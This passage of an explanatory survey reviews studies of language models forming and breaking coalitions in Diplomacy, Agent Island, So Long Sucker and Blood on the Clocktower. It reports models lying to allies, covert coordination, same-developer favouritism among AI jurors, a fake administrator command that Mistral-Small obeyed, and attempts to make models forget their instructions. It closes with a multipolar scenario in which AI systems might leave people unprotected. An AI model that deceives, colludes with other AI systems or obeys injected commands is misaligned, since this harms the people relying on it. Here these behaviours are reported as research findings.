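In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested how easily one model could talk others out of a coalition. They set up a position in which the other six powers were all Turkey's enemies, and had Mistral-Small play all six. Several models played Turkey. Each had one round of negotiation to improve Turkey's relationships, using an assigned method of persuasion. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Turkey could also send a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey, which improved the recorded relationships more than twice as much as the best ordinary method.

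The experiment stopped after the negotiation, so nobody knows whether the six powers would have changed their orders as well. It also used only one small model as the target, and other models may be harder to fool.

### Writing like a person

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models negotiate in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring the other player. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which would account for about 6 per cent of the variation. Success may explain part of this correlation, because a player who is doing well has more moves to discuss and more people willing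 to talk.

Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters reply to a player's last message. The largest model's tactics were closest to people's, and those of a model trained mainly for mathematics and programming were furthest away. All three used too little reassurance and offered too few personal opinions. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain centres brought all three closer to human style.

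None of these models played a game, so there is no evidence that the more human style would win more allies. Cicero also learned from human messages but was still less persuasive than people.

### Detecting a coalition from messages and orders

A player or an outside observer may want to know which powers are working together at a given moment. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, treat a coalition as a set of agreements between pairs of players. Each agreement assigns an order to one unit from each player. Their method looks for agreements, then estimates which ones the players will keep.

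To find agreements, GPT-4o lists the provinces that two players mention in their private conversation. One of Cicero's models then predicts each unit's orders twice, with and without the conversation. Suppose the model predicts that Italy's fleet will stay where it is, but when given Italy's conversation with Austria, it predicts that the fleet will sail to the eastern Mediterranean. If the two players also mentioned that sea, they probably agreed on the move. A simple classifier, trained on examples labelled by hand, makes the final decision about whether they agreed.

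| Method | Share of reported agreements that were real | Share of real agreements found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26% | 47% |
| Predicted orders alone | 43% | 45% |
| Both combined | 63% | 48% |

For every 100 real agreements, the combined method finds 48 and reports about 28 that don't exist. GPT-4o alone finds almost as many but reports more than 130 false ones. The task is harder because agreements are rare. Only 2.6 per cent of the cases that Kulkarni and colleagues labelled contained one. The labels came from five games, and the test used a fifth of those labels, which included about 90 real agreements.

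The second step estimates whether the players will keep an agreement. For an agreement between France and England, the score is

(value to France) × (France's belief that England will keep it) × (value to England) × (England's belief that France will keep it).

Because the four numbers are multiplied, a bargain that is very good for France still scores low if England has little reason to honour it. Kulkarni and colleagues used this score to rank each agreement against alternatives that gave the same units different orders. Agreements that the players kept ranked first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those they broke. A ranking based only on the estimated value of the resulting position barely separated the two groups.

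The method also gives a rough figure for human reliability. Players carried out 8,344 of the 11,008 agreements it found in the human games, or 76 per cent. The four models that Duffy and colleagues studied kept between about half and two-thirds of their promises, but the two studies defined and identified promises differently. The human figure may also be too high if agreements that players meant to keep are easier to detect.

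Using this method on language models would require access to all their private messages. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that players make every agreement through messages in ordinary language. This excludes coalitions that use a code and those that never discuss their plans, such as the six copies of DORA that worked together through shared conventions. They tested the method only on games between people, and the Cicero model it depends on learned from human messages.

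### Agent Island and its jury

Diplomacy gives a losing player many ways to decide the winner, but these are hard to separate from ordinary play. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game that turns kingmaking into a formal vote. The game is modelled on the television contest *Survivor* and has seven players, each a different language model with an anonymous name.

In each of the first five rounds, every player chooses another to talk with privately. All the players then make a public speech and vote in secret to eliminate someone. Two finalists remain, and the five eliminated players form a jury that elects the winner. A finalist needs three jury votes, so one who ruthlessly eliminated rivals must then ask them for support.

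Murphy gives each model a skill number. The chance that a model wins is

its own skill ÷ the sum of the skills of all seven players.

The method estimates the skills that best fit the results, so a win against strong players counts for more than a win against weak ones. Over 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.73 to 7.97. Against six players with a skill of 1, it should win about 48 per cent of games, more than three times its share if all seven were equally skilled. It won 68 of the 152 games it played. GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex third with 2.86, too close to tell which is better. Some of the other models played fewer than 20 games, so their ratings are unreliable.

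Jurors favoured finalists from their own developer. Murphy looked at games in which the two finalists came from different developers and controlled for the general popularity of each developer's models. A juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if both came from the same developer (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI, at 15.7 points, and smallest for Anthropic, at 3.7. Only OpenAI's was statistically significant on its own.

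A small bias can matter in a jury of five. Suppose an OpenAI model faces an equally convincing finalist from another company, and two of the jurors are OpenAI models. If each of those two has a 65.7 per cent chance of voting for the OpenAI finalist, and the other three jurors are equally likely to vote for either, the OpenAI finalist's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 62 per cent.

The players had anonymous names, so the jurors couldn't look up which ones were related to them, but they may have recognised a writing style. Models with similar training may also find the same arguments convincing, so a juror could favour related models without recognising them. Either way, as Murphy points out, a model's chance of winning may depend on who else is playing, while the rating method assumes that its skill is the same whoever the other players are. OpenAI's many models may have helped each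 other up the ranking, but this can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 is so far ahead of OpenAI's other models, since they would have had the same help.

In one game that Murphy publishes, two players formed a pair without admitting it. With five players left, PXBB and XTFR had agreed to treat accusations about secret alliances as a warning sign, and both described this in nearly the same words in their speeches. A third player, QSZX, pointed out the similarity and accused them of coordinating. PXBB, XTFR and a partner of XTFR's then voted QSZX out, giving the accusation as their reason. Two rounds later, PXBB and XTFR eliminated that partner too. They met in the final, which PXBB won.

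Murphy warns that the models had nothing at stake, since they received no reward for winning, and might behave differently if they did.

### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists designed the four-player game So Long Sucker in 1950. Players put coloured chips on piles and try to capture the piles. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated unless somebody gives them one, and the last survivor wins. Players may make any agreement, but nothing enforces it, and no one can win without eventually betraying an ally.

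In January 2026 a developer had four language models play it against each other. The results are on a web page, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, rather than in a reviewed paper. The winner depended on how many chips each player started with, because more chips make for a longer game:

| Model | 3 chips, about 17 turns | 5 chips | 7 chips, about 55 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
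| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

In longer games, Gemini repeatedly offered to keep an ally's chips safe in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. Once it was strong enough, it announced that the bank had closed. The models could write private notes, and the developer found 107 cases in which a note contradicted what the model was telling the others. In one, Gemini was offering Yellow a partnership while privately planning to ally with Blue and eliminate Yellow.

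GPT-OSS never used the private notes. The developer concludes that it made plausible promises without tracking what was true, but a model can track the truth without writing it in those notes.

The reversal probably reflects a real difference between short and long games, but its size is very uncertain. All the percentages for the seven-chip games are multiples of ten, which would fit a sample of only ten games. In that case, Gemini's seven wins would be compatible with a true win rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. An earlier account of the project gave Gemini's win rate in these games as 90 per cent, not 70.

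The number of games also differs, with 146 games among the models on the web page and 162 in the earlier account. The difference of 16 equals the number of games in a separate set that Gemini played against itself. The page also lists 605 games with a human player. Adding these to the 146 makes 751, but the page gives a total of 698 with no explanation for the difference.

### Copies of Gemini at one table

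In the 16 separate games, four copies of Gemini 3 Flash played each other. They kept proposing to take turns in a fixed rotation, and the word "rotation" appeared 377 times, compared with 12 times in the games against other models. They never mentioned an "alliance bank", a phrase that appeared 23 times in the other games. The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to do the same and exploits players it recognises as weak.

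Each copy won about a quarter of the games, which isn't evidence of cooperation because four copies of the same program must average 25 per cent each, apart from any seat advantage, however badly they treat each other. The lack of any mention of the bank isn't strong evidence either. It was mentioned 23 times in 146 games, so we would expect only two or three mentions in 16 games at the same rate, or about ten if four Geminis mentioned it four times as often as one. The mentions probably came in clusters, so 16 games might contain none by chance.

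The increase in talk about rotation is too large to be luck, but it could have happened without Gemini recognising its opponents or judging their strength. If one copy of Gemini is inclined to propose taking turns, the other three are probably inclined to accept. When GPT-OSS or Kimi K2 answered differently, the conversation would have gone another way. The rotation would then be a convention, like those that copies of DORA learned in Diplomacy, except that the Gemini copies discussed theirs openly.

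### Three models against a person

From 19 January to 19 February 2026, anyone could play So Long Sucker online against three models. People finished 605 games and won 535 of them (88.4 per cent), where an equal share would have been 25 per cent. The three models together won the remaining 11.6 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent. It had won 70 per cent against other models, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean it played much worse, because people won most of the games.

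Only a tenth of the people who opened the game finished it. If losing players had tended to quit, the human win rate would be too high. The web page's evidence against this is that nobody had been eliminated yet in 98 per cent of the abandoned games. A person can be losing before anyone is eliminated, but dropouts can't explain the whole result. Even if all 512 people who reached turn 20 but didn't finish had lost, people would have won 48 per cent of the games that got that far.

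The models mostly fought each other. When a model captured a pile and could eliminate a chip, it chose another model's chip 86 per cent of the time and the person's 14 per cent. If it had chosen evenly among its three opponents, it would have picked the person's a third of the time. The person was usually winning, but the three models did not join against that player as Alice and Bob did against Carol.

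Using three copies of the same model didn't change this. People won 92.8 per cent of 207 games against three copies of Kimi K2. Unlike the copies of DORA, which had trained together for Diplomacy, copies of a general-purpose model may share habits but none that help them cooperate.

The developer also claims that mixed teams of models were harder to beat. This claim depends mostly on one mixed team that played only five games, of which people won 60 per cent. The next hardest team was three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which people beat in 69.2 per cent of 13 games. Against three copies of Gemini 3 Flash, people won 88 per cent of 25 games, almost the same rate as against the most common mixed team.

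In 12 games, people tried to take control of a model by telling it to forget its instructions. None of the models obeyed, unlike Mistral-Small, which obeyed Turkey's fake command. But these people still won all 12 games, so their opponents were not strong players.

### Blood on the Clocktower and teams that can't split

In all the games above, players choose their allies and may abandon them, but Blood on the Clocktower assigns each player to a good or an evil team at the start, and each team wins or loses together. The good players are in the majority, but only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills somebody. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

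Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. The best player was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a gap that corresponds to winning about 92 per cent of games between the two.

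Ratings in this game can be imprecise. On Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking of other models, the top two were 4 points apart after 34 and 26 matches, each with a margin of error of about 100 points. But a gap of 430 would be far too large to be due to chance even if Patel's ratings were that uncertain. The models that lost to people at So Long Sucker were older and mostly small, so that result may not apply to models like Astra.

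In one of Patel's games, copies of Astra formed the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would still help the team after its death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player with the power to identify the dead then confirmed that the executed player had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

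The sacrifice made sense because the dead player shared in the victory. In So Long Sucker or Diplomacy, a player who sacrificed itself for an ally would lose, and the ally would have no reason to repay it. The evil players in Clocktower have to coordinate in secret, invent lies that fit together and change them as new information comes out. But they don't have to worry that a partner will accept a better offer, because the rules don't allow one. The game tests how well a coalition can deceive outsiders when its members have no reason to betray each other.

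The members of each team were also copies of one model, which may have helped them guess each other's plans. An evil team made up of different models would have the same reason to cooperate but less in common, so its results would help show how much of Astra's success depends on playing with copies of itself.

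## Promises, contracts and punishment among learning agents

The evil players in Blood on the Clocktower can trust each other because the rules put them on one team. Where players choose their own partners, they need another reason to trust their allies. One possible reason is a binding commitment, a promise that the player who makes it cannot break, or can break only by losing more than they gain. Several research groups have studied whether learning programs form alliances without such commitments, and how commitments change the game.

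### The alliance dilemma

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied a family of three-player games in which each player in effect shows heads or tails and the three divide a prize of 1. Two numbers between 0 and 1, p and q, determine how much goes to a player who is alone with its face:

| Faces shown | The odd player gets | Each of the others gets |
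|---|---|---|
| all the same | (nobody is odd) | ⅓ |
| two heads, one tails | p | (1 − p)/2 |
| one heads, two tails | q | (1 − q)/2 |

If p and q are both 0, the odd player gets nothing and the others get ½ each. Hughes and colleagues call this game Matching, but it is the odd-one-out game that Alice, Bob and Carol played earlier, with every payoff divided by 6 and raised by ⅓. If p and q are both 1, the odd player takes the whole prize. Hughes and colleagues call that game Odd One Out, so to avoid confusion we can call it Lone Winner. (The main text of their paper gives other values of p and q for the two games, but these are the ones that fit its descriptions.)

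Suppose Carol always shows heads. In Matching, Alice and Bob can cooperate by both showing tails, which leaves Carol with nothing. In Lone Winner, they cooperate by showing heads, because Carol takes everything if they both show tails.

| Alice and Bob | Matching | Lone Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | ½ each | ⅓ each |
| Only one cooperates | 0 for that player, ½ for the partner | 0 for that player, 1 for the partner |
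| Neither cooperates | ⅓ each | 0 each |

Hughes and colleagues call such a situation an alliance dilemma. While the third player keeps to a fixed strategy, the other two would both do better if they cooperated, but each has a reason to hold back. The reason may be greed, as in Lone Winner, where a player whose partner cooperates can raise its share from ⅓ to 1 by holding back. It may also be fear, as in Matching, where a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of ⅓. Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 games at random from this family and tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player in each. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one strategy created an alliance dilemma.

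They then had Alice and Bob learn by reinforcement, which means that each program becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. In Matching, both learned to show heads like Carol. If Bob shows tails, Alice gets ½ whichever face she shows. If he shows heads, she gets ⅓ for heads and nothing for tails. Heads therefore gives her a higher average reward as long as Bob sometimes shows it, and the same is true for him. Because Carol is predictable, Alice and Bob could leave her with nothing by both showing tails, but they never learn to cooperate.

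Carol did even better in Lone Winner. The learners tended towards both showing tails, which gives her the whole prize. If Alice and Bob had taken turns at being the odd player, they would have averaged ½ each and left her with nothing.

### Giving chips away

Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

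If everyone discards their chips, nobody has any at the end and each player gets ⅓ of the prize. If Alice and Bob give each other their chips while Carol discards hers, those two get ½ each. But if Alice gives Bob her chips and he discards his, Bob wins the whole prize. A player may therefore discard out of greed, to win everything, or out of fear of giving and getting nothing back.

Three independent learners soon stopped giving and ended in a three-way draw. When Hughes and colleagues replaced Bob with a bot that copied whatever Alice did, Alice learned to give and the two of them shared the prize. A reinforcement learner can thus learn to ally with a partner that is already reliable, but in these games two learners did not become reliable partners for each other.

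Once Alice and Bob were exchanging chips, Carol's choices no longer affected her own reward, and her play became random. She was then a kingmaker, since giving either of them a chip could break their tie, but she had no preference between them.

### Contracts that the game enforces

Hughes and colleagues next let the players sign contracts. On every turn, a player may offer a contract that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two players offer the same contract, it takes effect and the game's software stops them from taking any other action. The agents learn which contracts to offer from the game's rewards, just as they learn their moves.

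When two players could sign contracts and the third could not, those two consistently shared the prize. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the pair. They signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips, and in 50 games played after training, players who had signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips. These contracts cover only the next action, so they don't determine who will be partners later. The core of the game is still empty, and the player left out can always try to replace one of the partners.

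Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic output. The agents exchanged no chips before contracts were introduced, and exchange grew once they could sign them. But the total prize is 1 with or without contracts. Compared with a three-way draw, each of the two partners gains ⅙ and the excluded player loses ⅓.

In a second version, the software fines players who break contracts instead of blocking their moves. A player has six turns to carry out its promise and is fined 1 if it fails. Withholding one promised chip can gain a player at most ½, by turning a loss into a draw or a draw into a win. The fine is larger than this gain, so it makes the promise binding.

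Learning was harder in this version. At the start of training, agents play at random, break their contracts and pay fines, so they learn not to sign contracts before they learn to keep them. Hughes and colleagues addressed this by making each agent propose a randomly selected contract with a probability of at least one half. The agents first signed contracts to discard chips, then discovered contracts to exchange them, and pairs again took the whole prize. The agents gave fewer chips than under the first kind of contract, probably because they didn't always keep their word.

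The fine still comes from outside the game. Diplomacy has no such authority, so any punishment there has to come from the players.

### Agreements between Diplomacy programs

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let programs trained for no-press Diplomacy make agreements for the coming turn. The programs made these agreements in standard forms instead of ordinary language.

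In one version, two players could agree only to peace, which meant that neither would move into a province the other occupied or a supply centre the other owned, or help anyone else do so. In the other, each player sent every other player a proposal with exact orders for both of them. Each player then chose one deal from those it had proposed or received, and a deal counted only if both partners chose it.

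To choose between exact deals, the programs simulate the next turn and estimate how each deal would change both players' chances of winning. They then multiply the two gains and choose the deal with the highest product, a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, they would prefer a deal that adds 2.5 percentage points to Alice's chance and 2 to Bob's (a product of 5) over a less even one that adds 4 and 1 (a product of 4). The programs measure each gain against what the player could expect without the deal, including from a deal with somebody else, so Alice has to give Bob more if Carol can make him a good offer.

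Kramár and colleagues first made all agreements binding and put these negotiators in games with programs that couldn't communicate. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent players with exact deals, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace agreements. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators and was greatest when only one player was silent. If every game has a single winner, a ratio of 2.49 means each of the six negotiators won about 15.6 per cent of games and the silent player about 6.3 per cent. Compared with an equal share, each negotiator gained just over one percentage point and the silent player lost eight.

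### Breaking agreements and punishing it

Kramár and colleagues then stopped enforcing agreements. The more sophisticated of their two "deviators" accepts agreements, assumes its partners will keep them, and plays whatever is best for itself. These deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators who always kept their word.

One defence is to stop making agreements with a deviator for the rest of the game. This reduced the deviators' advantage considerably, and in some games removed it. A stronger defence is to attack them. Once a partner has broken an agreement, a "sanctioning" agent chooses the moves that maximise

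(its own chance of winning) − (the deviator's chance of winning).

A sanctioning agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance of winning if this lowers the deviator's chance by more than one point. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

These deviators were easy to deter because they broke agreements for even a small gain, often early in the game. Kramár and colleagues also built a deviator that keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds for play against six sanctioning agents.

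| | Peace agreements | Exact deals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The last row gives relative differences, so an advantage of 1.7 per cent means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. Punishment had removed nearly all the profit from breaking agreements. The program's win rate was high in the games where it still broke them, partly because it waited until it was in a strong position.

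Kramár and colleagues programmed the sanctioning agents to punish, and found that a population of such agents is only nearly stable. Punishing a deviator leaves the punisher worse off, while everyone else benefits from a weaker rival. Each player would therefore prefer that others do the punishing, much as in the alliance dilemma. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games with the same opponents, or a reputation system, might be needed to keep learning agents cooperative.

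The sanctions also protect only players who have an agreement. If Alice and Bob agree to attack Carol and both do so, neither has broken a promise, so neither is punished. Sanctions can make an alliance against her more secure by discouraging betrayal.

### Programs that read each other

Players can also make their promises binding by letting others see how they will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

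Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 2 to a lone defector. Alice and Bob both submit this program:

*If the other program has the same text as this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 0 instead of 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Bob can't get the 2 by defecting, because Alice's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

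Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that comparing texts is fragile. If Bob writes a slightly different version of the same program, the two programs defect against each other although both players meant to cooperate. One solution is for each program to run the other and copy its choice. To stop the programs from running each other forever, each cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5 per cent. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average, with a program that cooperates, and every earlier program in the chain copies that choice.

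Cooper and colleagues suggest that players could also submit prompts for language models to interpret. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in program games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

### Finding the right player to punish

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so with the same 5 per cent chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 simulations on average. This grows to about 600 by the tenth level, and the process may never end. A program could save work by simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player.

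In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Alice can punish one of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other.

| What happens | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bob defects | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Bob defects and Alice punishes him | 3 | 8 | 6 |
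| Bob defects, Alice punishes him and Carol defects too | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| The same, but Alice punishes Carol | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Alice can't deter Bob by punishing him alone, since he would still get 8 by defecting and only 6 by cooperating. Carol has to punish him too, by also defecting. But if Alice's program runs only Carol's program, and Carol's defects, Alice can't tell whether Carol defected first or was punishing Bob. If Alice guesses wrong, Bob gets 11.

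Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program uses the sequence to work out how far along it is in an imaginary repeated game, and any program it simulates starts at an earlier point. The simulations therefore end, and Alice's program has access to the whole imaginary history, including who defected first. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's text comparison can, although cooperation is still possible in this example.

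### Two programs against a third

For any number of players, Tennenholtz has everyone submit the same long program, which contains each player's part in an agreement and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's program differs, the others use the strategies that hold that player to the lowest average payoff they can. He proves that this can sustain any agreement that gives each player at least that average. He assumes that the punishers randomise independently, and in the odd-one-out game such punishers cannot hold a player below 0. Since the payoffs in that game add up to 0, the only agreement that qualifies gives everyone 0.

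The proof covers only players who deviate alone, so Carol can still lose to a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob both replace their programs with ones that follow a coin she can't see. Carol's program detects the changes, but it punishes only the first deviator on its list. That punishment needs the help of the other player, who has also deviated, so Carol again loses 1 per round.

Alice and Bob can also use inspection to hold their alliance together. Both submit a program that follows the secret coin if the other's program has the same text and otherwise tosses a separate fair coin. This stops Bob from gaining by revealing the secret coin to Carol, which makes him trustworthy to Alice and leaves Carol worse off. To join Carol in showing the opposite face, Bob would have to submit a different program, and Alice's program would then stop following the secret coin. He could then average at most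 ½, which he already gets from the alliance.

Carol is safe in this game if she can see everything, including the random numbers. Her program can then read the coin and show the same face, so everyone gets 0. But in Gifting, Alice and Bob don't need a secret. They can publish programs that give each other chips if the programs' texts match and discard the chips otherwise. Carol can read both programs and still gets nothing. Because any two players can hold the third to 0, both this alliance and the three-way draw satisfy Tennenholtz's condition. Inspection can make either outcome stable, and his theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

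Carol can bid for Bob until the players submit their programs. Once Alice and Bob have committed, her offers come too late, so a binding commitment may end the cycle of bidding with whatever coalition exists at the time.

The same thing can happen outside games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. Such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, because a seller that cuts its price gains few customers once the others match it. Customers then pay the higher price, although they are not part of the arrangement.

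### Contracts among language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts with six language models in four games. One is a public goods game with three players. In effect, each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the contributions grow by half before all three players share them equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5. If one player keeps its unit while the others contribute, it ends with 2 and they end with 1 each.

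Each model proposes a contract that sets payments between the players for particular actions, and the models vote on which to use. A contract might require anyone who doesn't contribute to pay 0.3 to each of the others. A player who kept the money would then gain 0.5 but pay 0.6. Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100 per cent, where everyone cooperates. Averaged over the four games, the models reached 7 per cent without any help, 59 per cent when they played the same partners repeatedly and 80 per cent with contracts.

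All three players in the public goods game gain from full cooperation, so these results show that language models can use contracts for everyone's benefit. The results give no direct evidence on whether two models would use a contract to exclude a third.

Contracts in ordinary language also need an interpreter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), before play begins, agents negotiate which tiles they will cover for each other. In one version, another language model reads the whole negotiation on every turn and decides whether a proposed move falls under the agreement. A vague promise or a mistake by this judge can therefore leave a partner unprotected.

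Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied announcements with no such judge by having three leading models play six repeated games in groups. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then acted. The private plans let the researchers distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind, which Cicero's messages alone did not allow. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned the lie in more than 90 per cent of the cases where they broke an announcement. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

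Some models treated an announcement as binding, while others did not. Mixed groups therefore had unequal payoffs from the first round, and the gaps lasted through all ten.

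## Conflict among several equally capable AI systems

The games described so far have fixed rules, and most end with a score or a winner. A conflict between AI systems over money, computers or territory might have neither. It is still tempting to reason about it as if it were a chess match: if two equally capable AI systems cancel each other out, then five of them should too. Political scientists call a conflict among three or more independent powers of comparable strength multipolar. The step from two sides to a multipolar conflict needs four assumptions:

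1. Two equally capable AI systems cancel out when they face each other.
2. Each system stays as well protected when more systems of equal strength join the conflict.
3. If some systems combine against another, the rest will stop them.
4. Real conflicts are enough like the games and models for the conclusions to carry over.

The odd-one-out game shows that extra players can leave someone less protected than before. But a player that would lose to a coalition may still survive if nobody dares to form one. Political scientists have studied when this happens among states.

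### Two equal powers

In a fair two-player zero-sum game, perfect players break even on average over many rounds, but a war may happen only once. If two equally strong powers fight until one destroys the other, each may have had an even chance beforehand, but only one survives. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-sided crisis games. Every game had a winner, including the three in which a model played a copy of itself.

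War also isn't zero-sum, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. This gives two powers a reason to settle. Suppose Alice and Bob are powers with 100 units of resources each, a war would destroy 20 of each side's units, and the winner would take everything left. With an even chance of winning, each expects 80 units from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 80.

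*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) describes how political scientists have built on this reasoning since James Fearon's work in 1995. In their two-player models, there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war. War breaks out only if the sides misjudge each other's strength or determination, or can't trust each other to keep the settlement. So two equal powers have good reasons not to fight, but equal strength doesn't guarantee peace.

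### Three powers with 100 units each

The balance of power is the traditional argument that several states can hold each other in check. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) puts this argument into mathematical form, assuming that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) models a similar problem as a game without enforceable agreements.

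A simplified version with three powers shows the main idea. Alice, Bob and Carol have 100 units each. The larger side in a war always wins and takes the loser's resources, equal sides can't defeat each other, and fighting destroys nothing. Alice and Bob together have 200 units to Carol's 100, so they can destroy her. What happens next depends on how they divide her resources:

| Alice and Bob after Carol's defeat | What follows |
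|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | Neither can defeat the other. |
| 160 and 140 | Alice can defeat Bob and take everything. |
| 200 and 100 | Alice can defeat Bob and take everything. |

Alice and Bob are each safe only if they get at least half of the spoils, and neither can be sure of an exact split in the middle of a war. Suppose Alice advances faster, so that she now has 150 units, Bob has 130 and Carol has 20. If Alice takes one more unit from Carol, she will be stronger than the other two together. Bob needs Carol's 20 units to match Alice's 150, so he has to stop attacking Carol and defend her, and she survives.

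Here Alice can use whatever she wins from Carol against Bob, whereas in the odd-one-out game Carol's losses in one round don't make Alice any more dangerous to Bob in the next. Wagner concludes that states can't stop their allies from taking advantage of a victim's division, and that this helps keep victims independent. He suggests the American and Soviet conflict over the division of Germany as a possible example. In his model, how much the victim keeps depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb the victim's resources and how quickly the other powers can redirect their forces.

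Carol may be able to do better than this by giving Alice half of her 100 units before the attack. Alice, Bob and Carol then have 150, 100 and 50 units, so Alice holds exactly half of the total. Bob and Carol can't defeat Alice, but they are just strong enough to stop her from taking more, and both have to help because one more unit would let her defeat them together. Bob is stronger than Carol, but if he attacks her, Alice may use the war to gain that unit, so he has a reason to leave Carol her remaining 50.

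Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with independently pointing out this solution to him. He adds that it works only if Bob can't respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise Bob can make Carol a counter-offer. If Alice then tries to take advantage of Carol's offer, Bob and Carol will both prefer to join against her.

Whether the powers in the example "cancel out" depends on what the phrase means. In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is system-stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It is resource-stable if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. Van Belle (1998) calls a resource-stable system "frozen" in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, which tests such models using a seven-player simulation with human players. In the example, all three powers can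 survive, but they can't all be sure of keeping their 100 units. Alice gains 50 without a fight and Carol loses 50, although they began as equals.

Wagner finds that systems with two to five powers can be stable even when one power's gain is always another's loss, and that three is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable number. In his results, the more stable of the peaceful distributions of power are unequal, which also counts against the idea that equality keeps the peace.

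He also finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. In the example, Bob protects Carol because he fears Alice. If Alice and Bob could bind themselves to take exactly 150 units each and never attack each other, Bob would no longer need Carol, and he and Alice could destroy her.

### Powers that nobody needs

Bob defends Carol only because he needs her help against Alice. With four powers holding 100, 100, 90 and 10 units, nobody needs the smallest one, because any two of the larger powers have more than half of the 300 units, and any one of them has less than half even with the smallest power's help. If a large power absorbs the smallest, it still can't defeat the other two together, so they have little reason to intervene.

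The same calculation applies to people in a world with several powerful AI systems. If people still control enough electricity, factories or weapons to shift the balance of power, each AI system has a reason to keep the others from taking them over. Otherwise, the systems can keep one another in balance without protecting people.

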